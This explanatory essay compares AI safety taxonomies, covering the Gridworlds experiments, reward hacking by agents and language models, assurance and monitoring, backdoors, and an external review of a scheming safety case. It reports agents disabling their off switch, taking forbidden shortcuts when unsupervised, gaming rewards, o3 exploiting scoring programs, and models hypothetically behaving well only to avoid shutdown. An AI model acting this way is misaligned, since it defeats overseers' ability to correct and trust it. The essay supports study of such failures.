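The 2016 scheme separates wrong objectives from poor learning by whether the harm would persist if the system learned perfectly. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned a similar distinction into a test that a program can run. They built small simulated worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each world has a *reward function*, R, which the agent sees and learns from, and a *performance function*, R*, which is hidden from the agent and scores what the designers really wanted.

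If R and R* differ, the world poses a *specification problem*. If they are the same, it poses a *robustness problem*, in which the agent has the right objective but something makes it hard to do well.

R* measures whether the agent completes its task as well as whether it behaves safely. An agent that never moves does no damage in these worlds, but it may score lower on R* than one that finishes the job unsafely. R* is closer to the reward function the designers would have written if they had thought of everything than to a measure of safety alone.

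### Eight problems under two heads

The suite covers eight problems in nine worlds, since reward gaming (Leike and colleagues' name for reward hacking) has two.

| Problem | What the agent faces | In the 2016 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification (R ≠ R\*)** | | |
| Safe interruptibility | A button that disables its off switch | Absent |
| Side effects | A short route that pushes a box into a corner for good | Side effects |
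| Absent supervisor | A forbidden tile that costs nothing when nobody is watching | Absent |
| Reward gaming | A boat race with a loophole; a bucket that makes dry tomato plants look watered | Reward hacking |
| **Robustness (R = R\*)** | | |
| Self-modification | A flask of whisky worth 5 points that makes most later moves random | Absent |
| Distributional shift | A bridge over lava that moves by one cell after training | Distributional shift |
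| Adversaries | A foe who hides the prize where the agent is least likely to look | Absent |
| Safe exploration | An island whose water breaks the robot | Safe exploration |

AI Safety Gridworlds puts the problems from the first branch of the 2016 scheme under specification and those from the third under robustness. It leaves out scalable oversight, the middle branch, because Leike and colleagues found it harder to build as a gridworld, not because they thought it unimportant. A third category, assurance, followed in 2018.

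### The boat race in numbers

The boat race is a simplified version of the video game in which a boat circled for bonus points. The track is a ring of eight cells, four of them marked with arrows. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point for every step. The designers want it to sail clockwise, so R* counts clockwise progress.

An agent that sails properly enters an arrow cell every second step. Its rewards alternate between +2 and −1, which adds up to 50 over a 100-step episode. It completes twelve and a half laps in that time.

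An agent that repeatedly steps onto one arrow cell and back also gets +2, −1, +2, −1 and ends with 50 points, but it completes no laps. The two reward sequences match at every step, so training on R cannot teach the agent to prefer sailing or give it a reason to abandon whichever behavior it learns first.

Taking away 3 points whenever the boat backs off an arrow cell would close this loophole.

### What happened in training

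Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent reinforcement learning methods, A2C and Rainbow. They ran each for 1 million steps in each world, with 20 random seeds (different random starting points). They dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable. This makes the averages more stable but leaves out the runs that would worry an engineer most.

In the specification worlds, both methods generally learned to earn high rewards but scored badly on R*. Their agents went back and forth in the boat race, pushed the box into the corner, stood in the bucket and took the forbidden short cut when the supervisor was away. The off switch was a partial exception, because A2C learned to disable it but Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as theory had predicted. Leike and colleagues say they expected the failures because neither method can find out about R*, so the results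 illustrate the definition more than they test it.

The robustness results are more informative because the agents had the right objective. In the lava world, the agents trained with the bridge in one place and were tested with it one cell higher or lower. In the test, A2C averaged −78.5 and Rainbow −72.5, when a good score would be about 40. Some agents ran into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. On the island, both methods learned the way to the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

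Success also depended on details of the learning method. Rainbow drank the whisky because its learning rule rates each move as if the best possible moves will follow, which is a bad assumption when drinking makes the agent move at random. With the Sarsa learning rule, which accounts for what the agent actually does next, it walked around the whisky. Against the foe, Rainbow made itself hard to predict by walking into a wall until a random exploratory move sent it left or right. This stopped working as training reduced the number of random moves.

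Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four language models through text versions of all nine worlds, without training them on the worlds or telling them the goals. All four nearly solved the island and the whisky world. The lava world remained difficult, with GPT-5-mini averaging −34 and the best model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaging −7.

In the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth like the agents of 2017, which Çağatan and Zhao call reward hacking. But in their 50-step episodes, either sailing the course or moving back and forth could earn 25 points, and GPT-5-mini averaged about 9, so it did badly by either measure. An environment with a faulty reward can therefore produce failures that the faulty reward doesn't explain, and an engineer has to classify the failure separately from the environment it happened in.

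### The case for putting specification first

Leike and colleagues argue, tentatively, that specification deserves priority in safety research. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In a robustness problem R equals R*, so a failure that matters to the designer also costs the agent reward.
2. An agent that maximises reward therefore has an incentive to become more robust.
3. In a specification problem, the agent loses nothing by leaving the faulty reward as it is, and may gain from the fault.
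4. As agents get better at earning reward, robustness problems should therefore tend to shrink, while specification problems will not.
5. Safety researchers should concentrate on the problems that better agents won't fix.

An experiment in Gallego (2026), *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, happens to test the second and third steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash played five of the gridworlds in rounds of three episodes and wrote themselves new instructions after each round. In one version they saw only their rewards, and in another they also got an unexplained warning whenever a step had been dangerous.

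With a fixed prompt, both models drank the whisky and finished with about 1 point. Models that could reflect on their rewards corrected themselves, learning to avoid the whisky and scoring 44. In the box world, reflecting on reward didn't help, and both models typically kept pushing the box into the corner, which earned 45 points of reward but only 35 of performance. With the warnings, they typically took the detour, which earns 43 points of both reward and performance. Each condition had only three repetitions, but the contrast is what we would expect if the argument is right.

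Çağatan and Zhao found the same when they trained small open models directly on reward. The gap between reward and performance widened, and larger models of up to 14 billion parameters did no better. They attribute this to the models settling on a rewarded behavior before discovering a safer one.

### Where self-correction fails

The whisky ruins nearly every episode in which the agent drinks it, so the agent soon learns that it is harmful. Rare disasters are harder to learn about. Suppose a delivery robot can take a risky route, where it crashes once in 100,000 trips and loses 1,000 points, or a safe route, which carries an extra penalty of 0.005 points per trip. Crashes lose the robot an average of 0.01 points per trip, so the safe route is better, and R correctly gives it a higher average reward. But a robot that makes 10,000 trips by the risky route has about a 90 per cent chance of never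 crashing. Until it crashes, all its experience favours the risky route, so it has no way to detect the incentive in the second step, even though that incentive exists.

The lava world has a similar gap. The bridge stays still during training, so an agent gains nothing by learning to cope with a bridge that moves. Being robust would help it only in the test, when it has stopped learning.

On the island, the agents did correct themselves, but only by falling into the water a hundred-odd times. For a real robot, those accidents are the harm that safe exploration is supposed to prevent. The island also fits the definition imperfectly, because R* is supposed to capture what the designers wanted but omits one of their requirements. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to stay dry even while learning, and gave it a separate signal for its distance from the water. That requirement appears in neither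 R nor R*, and the two methods could not use the signal.

Pushmeet Kohli, who led a team at DeepMind working on safe and robust AI, treated robustness as more central. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (2019), he said that robustness and machine learning in general "are not different from each other", and agreed with a comparison to bridges, which nobody designs first and makes safe afterwards. He compared safety work to wearing a seatbelt, which will probably make no difference on a one-kilometre drive but might well determine who completes a drive around the world.

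Kohli's team searched for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. One of its methods used an adversary that looked at a system's answers and chose the next question to provoke a worse answer. Another used a few equations to describe a whole range of inputs and worked out what a network could do on any input in that range. Methods like these can find the delivery robot's crash without running 100,000 trips.

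Kohli's view partly supports the argument for specification. If robustness is part of making anything that works, companies will pay for it anyway, and safety researchers might do more good elsewhere. Kohli also thought that deciding what to verify was harder than verifying it. The disagreement is over whether ordinary development will find the rare failures, and his comparison with software gives reason for doubt. He pointed out that after decades of work on security, attackers still find bugs that programmers missed.

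### Do more capable models become safer?

If the argument is right, scores on robustness tests should rise with general ability and scores on specification tests should not. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) report relevant figures in *Safetywashing*, although they didn't sort their tests into these two groups. They combined 12 standard benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely scores on various safety tests correlated with it. For image models, they used accuracy on a standard set of photographs as the capability score. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rank the models in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in reverse order.

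| Safety test | Nearest gridworld problem | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that image models find hard | Distributional shift | 0.98 |
| A fixed set of questions written to fool older language models | Adversaries | 0.82 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards) written by people | Adversaries | −0.31 |
| Small changes to an image, computed to fool the model | Adversaries | −0.42 |
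| Avoiding sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | Reward gaming | −0.67 |

The first two rows fit the self-correction argument well, because better models stopped failing on fixed sets of difficult inputs. The sycophancy result also fits, if sycophancy comes from rewarding models for answers that people like.

Leike and colleagues class resistance to adversaries as robustness, but more capable models resisted jailbreaks and computed image changes no better than less capable ones, and perhaps slightly worse. One likely reason is that a model earns little reward for being hard to attack unless someone attacks it during training. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers leave aside problems that scale will probably solve. By that standard, researchers should keep working on attacks but could leave aside unusual photographs.

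A test's scoring method can also hide a problem. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score also depends on accuracy itself, and its correlation with accuracy among language models was 0.96. The other measure isolates the mismatch, and its correlation with accuracy was only 0.20. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would conclude that models become less overconfident as they improve.

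Later studies have found weak links between capability and safety, in both directions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more general knowledge were better at completing customer service tasks (correlation 0.60) but tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). With 40 models instead of 21, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. The paper also warns against small samples, because an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks (−0.64 with seven models) vanished with 18. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards risky behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general quality and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

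These results support the third step of the argument better than the fourth. Greater capability doesn't reliably fix either faulty objectives or poor robustness. The case for leaving robustness to ordinary development is good for failures that are common and heavily penalized in training, but poor for rare failures and deliberate attacks.

### Who writes R*?

The gridworld test classifies a problem by comparing the reward function with the performance function. The test is less objective than it looks, because someone has to write the performance function, and two of the gridworlds switch between the specification and robustness categories depending on who writes it.

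In the off-switch world, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, but half the time the off switch stops the agent, which then loses 100 points by the end of the episode, so the route earns −29 on average. Pressing the button that disables the switch makes the route 12 steps long and always earns 38, so an agent maximising average R would disable the switch. Leike and colleagues score performance only on episodes without an interruption, where the direct route earns 42 and the button route 38. This is a specification problem because R and R* differ. Gallego also leaves out the interrupted episodes, but reports both functions on the remaining ones, where they are equal, and describes the world as one in which R always equals R*.

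The whisky world changes category in the opposite direction. Leike and colleagues count the 5 points for drinking in both the reward function and the performance function R*, so the problem is robustness. Gallego keeps the agent and the whisky the same but subtracts the points from R*, which makes it a specification problem.

Outside a gridworld, nobody has written down the performance function R*. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for. Two engineers could therefore agree about every event in an accident and still disagree about whether it was a specification problem or a robustness problem.

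### The absent supervisor

The forbidden tile lies on a short route to the goal. With Gallego's figures, the short route earns 47 points if the supervisor is absent and 17 if the supervisor is present and imposes a 30-point punishment. The long route always earns 41. The supervisor is present half the time, and the agent can see when. R* includes the punishment whether or not the supervisor is present.

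| Policy | Average reward | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Always take the short route | 32 | 17 |
| Take the short route only when nobody is watching | 44 | 29 |

Cheating only when the supervisor is absent earns the most reward, so a perfect learner would do it. By the test, this is clearly a specification problem. But the language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, which earns less reward than never taking it. If they had pursued the same reward better, they would at least have avoided the short route under supervision. Their low performance scores therefore come partly from a poor grasp of the task.

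The category also depends on how training went. If the supervisor had been present in every training episode, R and R* would have agreed throughout training. An agent that later took the short cut in an empty room would then have failed under new conditions, which looks like distributional shift. It might also have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, as in goal misgeneralisation. To repair this kind of failure, the developer needs training examples with nobody in the room. If the agent was instead rewarded for cheating during training, the developer has to change what it can gain by cheating. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections. If the agent can't tell when someone is watching, the short route earns 47 − 30p on average, where p is the share of episodes with an inspection. This drops below the long route's 41 once p exceeds one in five.

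### A reward model that errs on new inputs

A learned reward model substitutes for people's feedback during training. Its predictions may be accurate on behaviour that people have judged but wrong on behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

This is a specification problem for the agent, because the reward it receives differs from what people want. It is also a robustness problem for the reward model, because its objective was to match people's judgements and it failed to do so on unfamiliar inputs. Both descriptions are correct because the agent and the reward model are separate learning systems, each with its own objective.

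In their 2018 paper on reward modelling, Leike and colleagues show an agent exploiting a reward model's errors in an Atari game. Researchers stopped updating a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The model's predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed, because the agent had found the situations where the model most overestimated the reward.

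That paper expresses the hope that specification problems "should disappear" if a reward model learns people's intentions well enough. The problem would then be the reward model's robustness, and the self-correction argument does not apply there. A more robust reward model would take away the rewards that the agent earns from the model's mistakes, so the agent has no incentive to help improve it. In early experiments, it helped to keep collecting feedback while the agent trained, so that people could correct the reward model as the agent found its weaknesses.

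An engineer can still use the two categories in such a case by applying the test to each learning system separately. The result for the reward model is usually more useful, because the reward model is what needs fixing.

### A language model with no single reward

A language model deployed for a customer generally has instructions instead of a reward, and it was trained on several objectives: predicting text, scoring well with a reward model, and passing programming tests. The test doesn't specify which of these is R.

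R. Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective in the boat race was to complete laps. Its average performance rose from −9 to 22, so part of the failure came from not knowing the goal. But the related Thinking model scored 48 without being told the objective, so most of the remaining shortfall was probably due to a lack of skill. Changing the instructions and running the task again is a practical way to separate these two causes, at least where a developer can measure performance.

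This option fails for a model that understands the instructions and disregards them, as o3 did when it exploited scoring programs. If o3 did this because its training rewarded cheating, as METR suspects, then R has to mean the training reward, and the failure is a specification problem that predates the customer's instructions. The developer might be able to confirm this from training records, but the customer sees only the instructions and the result, and so can't tell whether to rewrite the instructions or switch models.

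## Assurance and monitoring

In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind kept specification and robustness as categories and added a third, *assurance*, which covers understanding, checking and correcting a system before and during its use. In 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* introduced a similar category called *monitoring*.

### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

The 2018 scheme compares three descriptions of a system. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) explain them using the example of a robot that moves a mug.

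- The **ideal specification** is what the designers want. The robot should move the mug within a certain time without breaking it or anything else.
- The **design specification** is what they build in. It could be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place.
- The **revealed specification** is what the robot does in use.

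If the robot grips the mug so hard that it cracks, the fault lies between the ideal and the design specification, because the formula has no term for cracks. The formula did encourage keeping a distance, so if the camera misjudges a wine glass in poor light and the robot's arm knocks it over, the fault lies between the design and the revealed specification.

Researchers who adopted the scheme have drawn its categories differently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) places specification problems in the first gap, between wishes and blueprint, and goal misgeneralisation in the second, between blueprint and behaviour, because the system competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions even though training rewarded the right one. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) defines a specification problem as a divergence between the intended goal and the resulting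 behaviour, which spans both gaps. By that definition, the broken wine glass is a specification problem as well as a robustness problem.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) limits specification problems to the first gap but counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as part of the blueprint. Under this definition, a designer who trains a cleaning robot only in factories has made a specification mistake, and much of distributional shift becomes a specification problem rather than a robustness problem. The categories overlap least if the blueprint includes only the objective and specification problems are limited to the first gap.

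Rudner and Toner give a real example of that first gap. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on the CVs of people the company had hired. The tool learned to rate CVs lower if they contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon wanted strong candidates, but the blueprint was in effect to find people who resembled past hires, and the tool did that well.

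Sometimes behaviour alone doesn't show which gap caused a failure. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's preferences between answers, gave a user detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. *Goal Misgeneralization* offers two explanations. If training contained mostly harmless questions, the model may have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be a failure in the second gap. But OpenAI had told the people judging the answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, which would be a failure in the first. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the judgements on such questions were inconsistent. Without access to those judgements, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right, even by testing the model repeatedly.

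### Monitoring plus enforcement

Ortega, Maini and colleagues divided assurance into two kinds of work, as Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems* reports. *Monitoring* means inspecting a system to analyse and predict its behaviour. It includes interpretability, the study of why a system makes its decisions. *Enforcement* means controlling and restricting what the system does, and includes being able to interrupt it.

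The failed emergency stop in the 2019 driverless truck accident, which fitted no branch of the 2016 scheme, falls under enforcement. So does the agent that disables its off switch, which DeepMind's "AI Safety Gridworlds" had classed as a specification problem a year earlier. Both classifications are reasonable, since the reward gave the agent a reason to disable the switch and the layout of the world let it do so. Engineers could change the reward or move the switch out of reach.

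### The scheme in policy writing

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) presented the three categories to policymakers in a series of briefs. Its overview describes assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. This definition covers monitoring but leaves out enforcement, so the truck's emergency stop again has no category.

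*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a CSET report built around hypothetical but realistic scenarios, uses a broader version of assurance. OODA Loop's *“AI Accidents” framework from the Georgetown University CSET* quotes the report's definition of a failure of assurance, in which the system "cannot be adequately monitored or controlled during operation". In the DeepMind scheme, assurance was mainly something engineers do, but *AI Accidents* treats its absence as a type of accident, alongside failures of specification and robustness.

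In one of the scenarios, managers at a chip factory tell their optimisation software to improve energy efficiency. The software overheats six new lithography machines, which cost $100 million each. With the machines destroyed, there are no chips to package, so the packaging line never starts up and can't have an unplanned outage. Arnold and Toner use this to illustrate a specification failure, but an operator who could have seen the plan in advance would presumably have stopped it.

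Rudner and Toner suggest that officials considering an AI system find out what objective its designers gave it and what perverse behaviour that objective might encourage. They worry most about faults that don't appear in tests. Their example is a recommendation system that keeps people on a website by showing some of them extremist material. The damage may become visible only after years or with millions of users, so checking a system after release is as important as checking it before.

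### Sorting by task

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues sort research by its purpose. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, monitoring research identifies hazards, and alignment research steers systems towards goals that are hard to specify. The fourth category, systemic safety, uses machine learning to reduce dangers, such as cyberattacks, in the setting where people run the systems.

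A footnote gives the rule behind the four categories. It treats risk as a product:

risk = how common the hazard is × how much people are exposed to it × how badly it hurts them

The risk from a wet floor is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so halving any one of them halves the risk. Systemic safety is like using a fan to dry the floor sooner, which makes the hazard rarer. Monitoring is like putting up warning signs, which reduce exposure by keeping people off the floor. Robustness is like the lower vulnerability of young adults, who are less likely than the elderly to be badly hurt by a fall. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, as if the cleaner had used less water.

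| Problem in the 2016 scheme | 2018 scheme | 2021 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Specification | Alignment |
| Reward hacking | Specification | Alignment |
| Scalable oversight | No clear place | Alignment and monitoring, in part |
| Safe exploration | Robustness | No clear place |
| Distributional shift | Robustness | Robustness to withstand it, monitoring to detect it |

Sorting by task can list a single mechanism in more than one place. In the last row, an unfamiliar input appears twice because it can call for two kinds of research. The effect is stronger for attackers and deception, which Hendrycks and colleagues chart as one hazard. They divide their four categories into twelve research problems, and according to their chart, work on six of these, spread across all four categories, directly reduces that hazard. This isn't a problem for someone choosing a research topic, but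 an engineer who knows that an attack caused an accident still has to search the whole scheme.

### What large models changed

Many of the problems in the monitoring category arise from models that learn from vast amounts of general data. A model trained on handwritten digits can do little except read digits, so its designers know its limits. GPT-3 learned arithmetic as OpenAI made it larger, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. Users of a model that worked with images and text discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request greatly improved the pictures.

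If a model has unexpectedly learned to give good instructions for building a bomb, its developer needs to know before releasing it. None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) covers looking for such abilities. Unexpectedly learning an ability, such as arithmetic, is not an accident in that paper's sense, because the objective may be fine, the learning has gone well and nobody has been harmed.

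Large models learn from unvetted web pages, where an attacker can plant material. Developers then build many products on one model, which spreads any hidden flaw to all of them. Engineers can't find the flaw by reading the code, because the model's behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than written instructions.

### Warnings and confidence

*Anomaly detection* picks out unusual inputs or behaviour so that an operator can step in or the system can switch to a safe fallback. It helps protect against both accidents and misuse, since people who misuse a system have good reason to try something new. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors that miss few anomalies and rarely raise false alarms, because people stop responding to alarms that are too often false.

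When dangerous actions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions. The operator gets about 1,009 alarms a day, of which about 1,000 are false. Checking them at a minute each takes almost 17 hours. If the detector flagged only 1 in 10,000 harmless actions, there would be about 19 alarms a day and nearly half would be real.

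*Calibration* helps people decide when to overrule a system. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a forecast 70 per cent chance of rain. In general, a share p of the answers a model gives with confidence p should be right.

Take a model that answers 1,000 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% |
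| 60% | 400 | 240 | 60% |

The model is overconfident in its more confident answers and well calibrated in the rest. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an average error of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points. This average can hide a large error in the answers that go unchecked. If a supervisor checks only the less confident answers and accepts the rest, the supervisor expects 30 mistakes among the 600 accepted answers and gets 90.

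Good calibration isn't enough either. This model answers 75 per cent of all the questions correctly, so it would be perfectly calibrated on them if it gave every answer a confidence of 75 per cent. The supervisor would then not know which answers to check. Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration even harder on data unlike the training data, which is where a supervisor would need it most.

### Honesty and hidden functions

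A model's text can mislead a supervisor as much as its numerical outputs can. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that language models gave fluent but entirely made-up explanations, and gave different ones when asked again. Some models also gave worse answers than they were capable of. One proposed test is to look for contradictions, because if a model's assertions are incompatible, they can't all match its beliefs. However, a model that always repeats the same falsehood would pass. An honest model can also be wrong if it has learned a common misconception.

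Hidden functions are the hardest to find by watching ordinary use. A *backdoor* is a flaw that an attacker plants in a model, which then behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. In one example, a face recognition system that controls entry to a building lets in anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery. A developer could test that system on a million visitors and miss the backdoor if none of them wore the jewellery.

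Researchers can test a detector of hidden functions by planting some and counting how many it finds. If it finds 18 out of 20, it probably works well on functions of that kind, but this is little evidence that it would find kinds nobody thought to plant.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that large research groups scan models for many possible unexpected abilities, concentrating on those that could create hazards. A developer who finds a dangerous ability then has to remove it, and it may be difficult to tell whether the ability is gone or only harder to bring out.

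The scheme gives all three monitoring problems (anomaly detection, trustworthy outputs and hidden functions) its highest importance rating. No other category gets that rating for all of its problems.

### Are these ways of failing?

Monitoring seems out of place in a list with wrong objectives and poor learning. Those two are failure mechanisms, while monitoring is something people do about failures, whatever caused them.

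The practical drawback is that the categories overlap. A specification failure that nobody notices in time is also an assurance failure, and the chip factory scenario may be an example. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, seems to avoid this. It lists four sources of accidents (specification, robustness, scalable oversight and safe exploration) and discusses monitoring separately as a control, alongside encryption and access policies. But its robustness and safe exploration categories overlap under the 2018 scheme, which counts unsafe exploration as a robustness problem.

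The objection applies more to the 2018 scheme and CSET's version of it than to the 2021 scheme. At the top level, Hendrycks and colleagues consistently sort problems by task (withstanding, identifying, steering and reducing) rather than by mechanism. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also uses a single principle other than mechanism. It follows the stages of safety engineering: specify what the system should do, validate that this is desirable, design and build the system, and verify the result.

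One defence of the mixed lists is that their categories can act as layers of protection. Hendrycks and colleagues draw their four categories as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. Suppose a robot has three safeguards that each miss one hazard in ten. If they miss independently, one hazard in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same camera, and it fails in 2 per cent of cases, at least 2 per cent of hazards get through, which is twenty times as many.

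This is a good reason to fund research on all the layers and to make sure they don't share a weakness, but it gives little reason to treat the layers as kinds of failure. Hendrycks and colleagues present the picture as a highly simplified model of safety research, and it can serve that purpose without assigning each accident to a layer.

A better defence is that going undetected is part of how harm happens. Suppose a cleaning robot throws away three cardboard boxes a day that the customer wanted to keep. The customer loses 6 boxes if someone notices after two days, but 180 if nobody notices for sixty. The robot's misjudgement explains why it threw away any boxes, but the other 174 would still be there if someone had been able to see what it was doing. An accident diagram of Leplat and Rasmussen's kind would include an arrow for the missing check, as for any other cause.

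This defence is too broad. Someone could always have added another alarm, so every accident would count as an assurance failure. A narrower rule would count only cases where a check existed and didn't work, or where the design made checking impossible. That would include the truck's emergency stop and a model whose reasoning nobody can interpret, but not a missing alarm that nobody had thought of. CSET's definition doesn't settle where the boundary falls, because people will disagree about what it takes to monitor a system "adequately".

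*The Missing Layer* (2026) proposes two axes instead of one list because each method helps with several failures and each failure needs several methods. It crosses five technical layers, such as specification and monitoring, with six concerns. The idea is right, but the concerns are themselves of different kinds, since they include alignment and robustness as well as governance and accountability.

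For classifying accidents, two simpler columns would do, one for how the failure began and one for why it lasted.

| Case | How it began | Why it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck, 2019 | A software change opened an area where people worked | The emergency stop failed |
| Amazon's CV tool | The objective was to find people like past hires | Engineers took several months to discover the bias |
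| The robot and the cardboard boxes | The new customers reuse boxes, unlike those in the training data | The robot was confident, so it never asked |

An engineer can then fix the problem listed in either column without arguing over which is the real cause. The second column may stay empty, because some failures do all their damage at once.

### What testing can establish

Most checking of models still consists of running them and looking at what they do. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) showed that what this finds depends heavily on which cases are tested. Its agents navigated mazes as well as people did on average, yet failed completely in some surprisingly simple mazes. Random testing almost never found these mazes. A deliberate search for bad cases took minutes to find failures that would otherwise have taken days.

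*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper accepts that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even that is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million failure-free miles. This also assumes that the roads stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to the cars.

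They recommend instead a proof, or a calculated limit on the probability of harm, based on a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of what is acceptable. In the 2018 terms, this would close the gap between blueprint and behaviour but not the one between wishes and blueprint, because a robot proven to obey its formula may still crack mugs if the formula has no term for them. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model acting in the open world.

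Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also hold that testing alone is not enough, but they rely on defence in depth. This makes the system less dependent on any single component, including the one that learned its behaviour from data.

### Checking models in 2025 and 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists high-confidence assurance and interpretability as areas that need research. In the 2025 version, the goal of assurance was to provide evidence that a system meets its specifications. The 2026 version adds evidence that the system is what its developers claim it to be, which matters to anyone who has to rely on those claims.

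Inspecting a model's internal workings could reveal things that its behaviour doesn't. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes two imaginary models that behave identically in training, one because it has the intended goal and the other because it expects its developers to shut it down if it misbehaves. No score based on outputs can separate them, but a tool that reads the model's internal computation might. Such tools exist, including the Gemini probes, although these performed poorly on long conversations.

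Developers also run regular tests for dangerous abilities, much as Hendrycks and colleagues recommended. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment, with an alert threshold below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the level. This assumption is sensible if abilities grow steadily, but Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 paper gives cases where performance went suddenly from chance to perfect. The gap between the threshold and the capability level helps only if it is wider than the largest jump between two rounds of tests.

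Some developers now set out their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. Its argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation.
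2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months. They praised it as unusually explicit and commended DeepMind for publishing its tests, but they found its scope unclear. The safety case doesn't define severe harm or specify whether "the model" includes the tools and safeguards around it. It also doesn't specify whether "internal deployment" means use by one team or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

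These are gaps in the ideal specification. Reviewers can't check whether a model is safe enough until someone writes down how much harm is too much, so these reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also disputed the claim behind the first premise, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident required anyone at the company to hide anything. The CrowdStrike case is a strong counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers'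 own threshold for severe harm.

Both cases show that someone with access to the right system can do enormous damage with one ordinary change. Neither involved a model acting against its developer, so they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous. But an unreliable model with that access could do the same damage without scheming, and the safety case is unclear about whether it covers such mistakes.

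The safety case may also go out of date quickly. It relies on the model lacking situational awareness and the skills needed for stealth, but situational awareness and some of those skills make a model more useful, so the company has commercial reasons to build them. The reviewers want the safety case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

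## Misuse and structural causes

People also use AI systems to do harm on purpose, and Amodei and colleagues deliberately left this out of their 2016 scheme. Near the end of their paper they name six related problems that their own five don't cover:

- **Privacy:** how to learn from sensitive data, such as medical records, without exposing anyone.
- **Fairness:** how to make sure that systems don't discriminate.
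- **Security:** what an attacker can do to a system.
- **Abuse:** how to prevent people from using a system to attack or harm others.
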